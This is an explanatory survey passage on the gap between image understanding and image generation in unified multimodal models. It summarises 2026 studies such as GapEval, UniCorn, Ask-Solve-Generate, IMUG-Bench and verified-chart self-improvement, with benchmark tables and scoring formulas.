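*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with GapEval, a set of 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. For example, a question may ask the model to identify a person or produce a picture of him. Another shows three ducks and two birds and asks the model to swap the numbers, either by writing "two ducks and three birds" or by drawing them. GPT-5-mini marked the answers against reference answers and agreed with people on 92% of a sample of 200.

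The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the eleven unified models, with the team's overall gap score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Knowledge: text | Knowledge: picture | Editing: text | Editing: picture | Reasoning: text | Reasoning: picture | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9% | 68.0% | 95.7% | 90.4% | 73.0% | 56.1% | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6% | 62.6% | 73.4% | 77.7% | 61.3% | 30.5% | 62.9 |
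| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 62.1% | 46.6% | 36.8% | 1.4% | 63.5 |
| BAGEL | 88.2% | 58.5% | 59.2% | 75.7% | 35.7% | 5.4% | 71.5 |
| OmniGen2 | 86.2% | 35.5% | 9.6% | 55.6% | 17.2% | 4.4% | 89.5 |

All eleven models did better in text than in pictures on knowledge and reasoning, but on editing, BAGEL, Gemini and OmniGen2 were better at changing a picture than at describing the changed picture in words. On the counting questions, no unified model got more than 25% right in text or more than about 15% in pictures.

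The gap score needs some care. It simplifies to

$$\text{gap} = 100 \cdot \frac{|d|\,e^{2(f-s)}}{1 + |d|\,e^{2(f-s)}}$$

where *d* is the difference between the model's estimated abilities in text and in pictures, *f* is the share of questions it fails in both forms, and *s* is the share it gets right in both. If *d* is 1, a model that fails 90% of the questions both ways and gets none right both ways scores 86. A model with the same *d* that gets 90% right both ways and fails none both ways scores 14. A high score can therefore mean that a model is bad at everything. One model, EMU3.5, scored 93 on counting with 3% of its text answers right and none of its pictures. The plain percentages are a better guide.

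To look for a cause, the team taught three models new associations through either naming or drawing, then tested whether they carried over to the other. One experiment swapped the names of familiar objects, such as a microwave oven and a rice cooker. If a model has a single store of knowledge, learning the swapped names should also change what it draws when asked for a microwave. Training on names greatly improved the models' naming but left their drawings nearly unchanged, and training on drawings had the reverse effect. A little more carried over when the objects were new to the models.

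Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that these models keep separate knowledge for reading and for drawing. Their experiments show that new associations rarely transfer between the two, but they are weaker evidence about knowledge from the original training. Practice may also matter. The model Show-o learned the swapped names within a few thousand steps but took much longer to learn to draw the swapped objects.

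### UniCorn: training on its own verdicts

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) compare the fault to conduction aphasia, a language disorder in which people understand speech but struggle to repeat it. Their method, UniCorn, has BAGEL teach itself to draw:

1. The model writes 5,000 requests for pictures in ten categories, using good earlier requests as examples.
2. It draws eight pictures for each request, varying the random starting point and the settings.
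3. It judges each picture against a marking guide, explains its reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 10.
4. Fixed rules turn the requests, pictures and verdicts into training exercises.
5. The model trains on these for 600 steps, which took about seven hours on eight processors.

Suppose the request is for seven frogs on a lake, and the best picture shows seven while a worse one shows five. The model is trained to draw the best picture from the request. It is also trained to recover the request from that picture, predict the verdict on a picture, and use the criticism to turn the picture of five frogs into the better one.

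Drawing improved on all six benchmarks. The score on GenEval, which checks the objects, colours, numbers and positions in a picture, rose from 78 to 82. The score on CompBench, which tests scenes with several elements, rose from 82.2 to 88.5, and its part about numbers rose by 13.1 points. Reading stayed about the same, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that they found no significant gain. The table compares UniCorn with a version trained only to draw the best pictures. TIIF tests drawing from short requests, and the other three benchmarks test reading.

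| Benchmark | BAGEL | UniCorn | Drawing exercises only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF (drawing) | 71.0 | 74.7 | 72.3 |
| MMBench (reading) | 84.6 | 84.1 | 24.3 |
| MMMU (reading) | 52.8 | 53.8 | 23.0 |
| MMStar (reading) | 65.0 | 65.0 | 21.0 |

Training the model only on drawing ruined its reading. Wang, Chen and colleagues had similar trouble with BAGEL, which completely lost one skill when they trained only the other. The related exercises prevented this and also account for much of the gain in drawing. Without the plain drawing exercises, the model still reached 73.4 on TIIF, although it continued to practise drawing by repairing bad pictures.

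BAGEL's judgement seems to have been good enough for constructing the training data. When a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, was used instead, the TIIF score was only 0.6 points higher. The score on one other drawing benchmark rose by 2.3 points, and the score on another fell by 1.0.

Han and colleagues also built UniCycle, in which a model draws a picture from a request and then answers questions about it. A separate model checks the answers against the request. BAGEL answered every question correctly for 36.6% of requests, and UniCorn for 46.5%. UniCycle comes close to testing interrogative understanding, but a model can pass by making two errors that cancel out, such as drawing five frogs instead of seven and then counting seven.

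### Training the reader too

UniCorn's training exercises all came from the model's own requests, pictures and judgements, which may be why it learned little from them about interpreting images. In *Ask, Solve, Generate*, Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to both interpret and draw images, using 10,000 existing images without captions or labels. They left the original model unchanged and added three small sets of trainable parameters, one for asking questions, one for answering them and one for drawing.

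For reading, the model asks a question about an image and answers it under seven different wordings. The answering role earns a reward for matching its own most common answer, as in majority voting on text. The asking role earns more for questions that are neither trivial nor hopeless. Agreement alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because a model may give the same answer seven times while barely preferring it. The method therefore also measures uncertainty about each of the first few words of the answer:

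$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here *p_v* is the probability of each possible next word, or part of a word. If the model gives "three" a probability of 0.55 and "four" 0.45, *H* is about 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, *H* is about 0.06. A model that always picks the more likely word would answer "three" in both cases, but only the first question is hard for it.

To train its drawing, the model captions an image, draws a new picture from the caption, and answers the same questions about both images. The reward rises when the answers match and when the new picture closely fits the caption. If the original shows two dogs and the new picture shows only one, the answers about the number of dogs should differ, which lowers the reward. But if the model miscounts the dogs in the new picture, it may reward a mistake.

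Thawkar and colleagues applied the method to three models, and all three improved at both generating and reading images. Each gained three points on GenEval. On MMMU, which asks college-level questions about pictures, they gained 2.2, 3.5 and 3.0 points. BAGEL rose from 55.3 to 58.8 on MMMU and from 82 to 85 on GenEval. Its starting scores were higher than in the UniCorn study, so the gains are not directly comparable, but only this method clearly improved reading.

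Separate runs with BLIP3-o, another open model, show how much each skill helped the other.

| Training | Reading (MMMU) | Drawing (GenEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 84 |
| Reading only | 52.5 | 83 |
| Drawing only | 50.6 | 86 |
| Both | 52.8 | 87 |

Improving the model's answering made the rewards for drawing slightly better, which raised its GenEval score by one point. Training on drawing added almost nothing to answering, and in the drawing-only run it could not have, because that run left the answering parameters unchanged. Thawkar and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the model's answering limits the whole method. When they trained all of the model's parameters on the same rewards, both skills ended slightly worse than they started.

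### Checking and redrawing without more training

A less demanding remedy is to have the model check each picture before the user sees it. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IMUG-Bench*, using conversations of two to six turns in which models answer multiple-choice questions and draw or edit pictures. One model, BAGEL, drew a picture and then judged whether it followed the request and kept the right details from earlier turns. If it rejected the picture, it described the problems and drew again, up to a set number of times.

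The team compared this with best-of-N, again using BAGEL as the judge, and with planning, in which BAGEL summarised the request and wrote a plan before drawing. Qwen3-VL-235B scored the pictures.

| Method | Average picture score |
|---|---|
| One picture, no check | 54.1 |
| Check, up to 1 redraw | 55.2 |
| Check, up to 2 redraws | 54.6 |
| Check, up to 3 redraws | 53.7 |
| Best of 2 | 54.8 |
| Best of 3 | 57.4 |
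| Best of 5 | 58.6 |
| Plan first | 65.9 |

Allowing one redraw raised the score a little, but allowing three left it slightly below the baseline. When the procedure reaches the limit, it keeps the last picture, even if an earlier one was better. A judge that wrongly rejects good pictures can therefore lower the score, as GPT-4 did when it rejected correct graph colourings. Best-of-N, which keeps every candidate available until the end, worked better. Planning helped most, and it doesn't require the model to judge a picture.

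The checks may have helped so little because the models were bad at interpreting their own pictures. BAGEL scored 25.3 on questions about pictures it had drawn earlier in the conversation, compared with 52.7 on questions with fixed answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 Image Mini scored 50.6 and 83.5, and the other six models also scored lower on questions about their own pictures. In one conversation, BAGEL and GPT-5 Image Mini both failed to extend a portrait to show the whole body. When asked about the shoes, each named a colour that did not appear in its picture.

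The drop does not measure only how well the model reads its own images, because the two sets of questions differ and a flawed picture may be harder for anyone to read. Still, it looks much like the weakness in interrogative understanding that West and colleagues found in GPT-4.

Editing an image can also help a model answer questions about it. In *Reversing the Flow*, Tong, Chang and colleagues (2026) had BAGEL edit an input picture, for example by sharpening it or extending the scene, and then answer a question using both versions. Its score rose from 50.9 to 55.1 on HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and invented details, and from 83.7 to 85.5 on MMBench. Its scores on two other benchmarks fell slightly. GPT-4o-mini chose the edits in these tests. Over three benchmarks, its choices raised BAGEL's average score from 62.6 to 64.9, while BAGEL's own choices raised it only to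 63.4, because BAGEL often chose superficial changes. The method also failed on text and charts, which BAGEL could not redraw accurately.

### Charts that come with correct labels

UniCorn and the self-consistency method both risk training on their own mistakes, as the label-free methods for text do. To keep such errors from building up, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses charts, because the program that draws a chart specifies every label, colour and value in it and so provides a source of truth outside the model. The same is true of tables and diagrams, but not of most scenes people ask image models to draw.

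Their version of BAGEL had already practised drawing charts and writing programs for them. Each further round has five steps:

1. The model draws a fixed set of charts and answers questions about them. Comparing its answers with the requests gives an estimate of which details it draws badly.
2. Fixed rules plan new charts, with 20% of the effort spread evenly and the rest directed towards the weak points.
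3. The model writes two programs for each planned chart. Separate software runs them, records what they draw, and rejects any chart that differs from the plan.
4. The software also changes one property of a correct chart, draws it again, and labels each question according to what the new chart shows.
5. The model trains on drawing the correct charts, answering questions about correct and altered ones, and writing programs that work.

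Suppose a request asks for red sales bars and blue cost bars, and the software swaps the colours. Because it made the swap, the software can label the requirement for red sales bars "not met" without using a model to check the picture. The model's judgement is used only to choose what to practise next. A misreading in step 1 can therefore waste effort but can't put a false label into the training data, much as a bad rating in DeepMind's proof search could not get a false proof accepted.

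Accuracy on BasicChartBench, the team's set of 52,169 questions about 840 charts, rose from 26.6% to 31.7% over three rounds. Continued training on the original data reached 27.3%. Most of the other comparisons stopped after two rounds, so they can't be used to break down the full three-round gain by cause. The table gives the two-round scores on BasicChartBench and the chart portion of StructT2IBench.

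| Training | BasicChartBench | StructT2IBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6% | 11.0% |
| More of the original data | 27.3% | 11.5% |
| Verified charts, spread evenly | 30.2% | 23.6% |
| Verified charts, aimed at the first round's errors | 31.1% | 24.1% |
| Verified charts, aimed anew each round | 30.8% | 25.3% |

Verified charts not targeted at the model's errors produced 3.6 of the 4.2 points gained on BasicChartBench and 12.6 of the 14.3 gained on StructT2IBench. Targeting those errors added the remaining 0.6 and 1.7 points.

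Correct labels may not fully explain the larger share. BAGEL reads a request with one set of parameters and draws with another. Continued training updated only the drawing set, whereas training on verified charts updated both together. When the team used the same verified data but trained the two sets separately, the StructT2IBench score after one round was 11.7%, compared with 20.6% for joint training. The two sets may therefore need to adapt to each other. This also fits the finding that what one set learns seldom transfers to the other.

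The charts remain poor. Accuracy on titles rose from 0.1% to 26.9%, but the outside judge read the correct value from a bar, point or slice only 3.0% of the time. It answered 96.5% of those questions correctly on properly drawn charts, so the drawings are mainly at fault.

BAGEL improved far more at reading charts than at drawing them. Over three rounds, its accuracy on questions about a fixed set of charts rose from 72.7% to 94.2%, and its accuracy at verifying charts rose from 17.0% to 84.1%. The initial 17.0% means that BAGEL started out weak at judging charts as well as drawing them.

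The model became too generous in judging its own drawings. Over two rounds, the share of requirements it considered met rose from 41.5% to 53.0%, while the outside judge's figure rose from 38.9% to 44.2%. After one round, it accepted the chart type in 90.8% of cases, while the outside judge did so in 71.8%. It had practised judging on clean charts drawn by programs, not on its own flawed ones. The experiments on text also suggest that a judge needs practice on its own current work. The training labels stay correct, but a judge that overlooks more errors will be less useful for deciding what to practise.

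Gains in reading charts did not carry over reliably to other images. The score on MM-Vet, a test with free-form answers, rose from 50.3 to 57.1, perhaps partly because the model's typical answer grew from 5 words to 51. The MMMU score fell in every round, from 52.1 to 48.9. Wang, Shi and colleagues attribute this to training data that had too little general material to preserve subject knowledge and multi-step reasoning.
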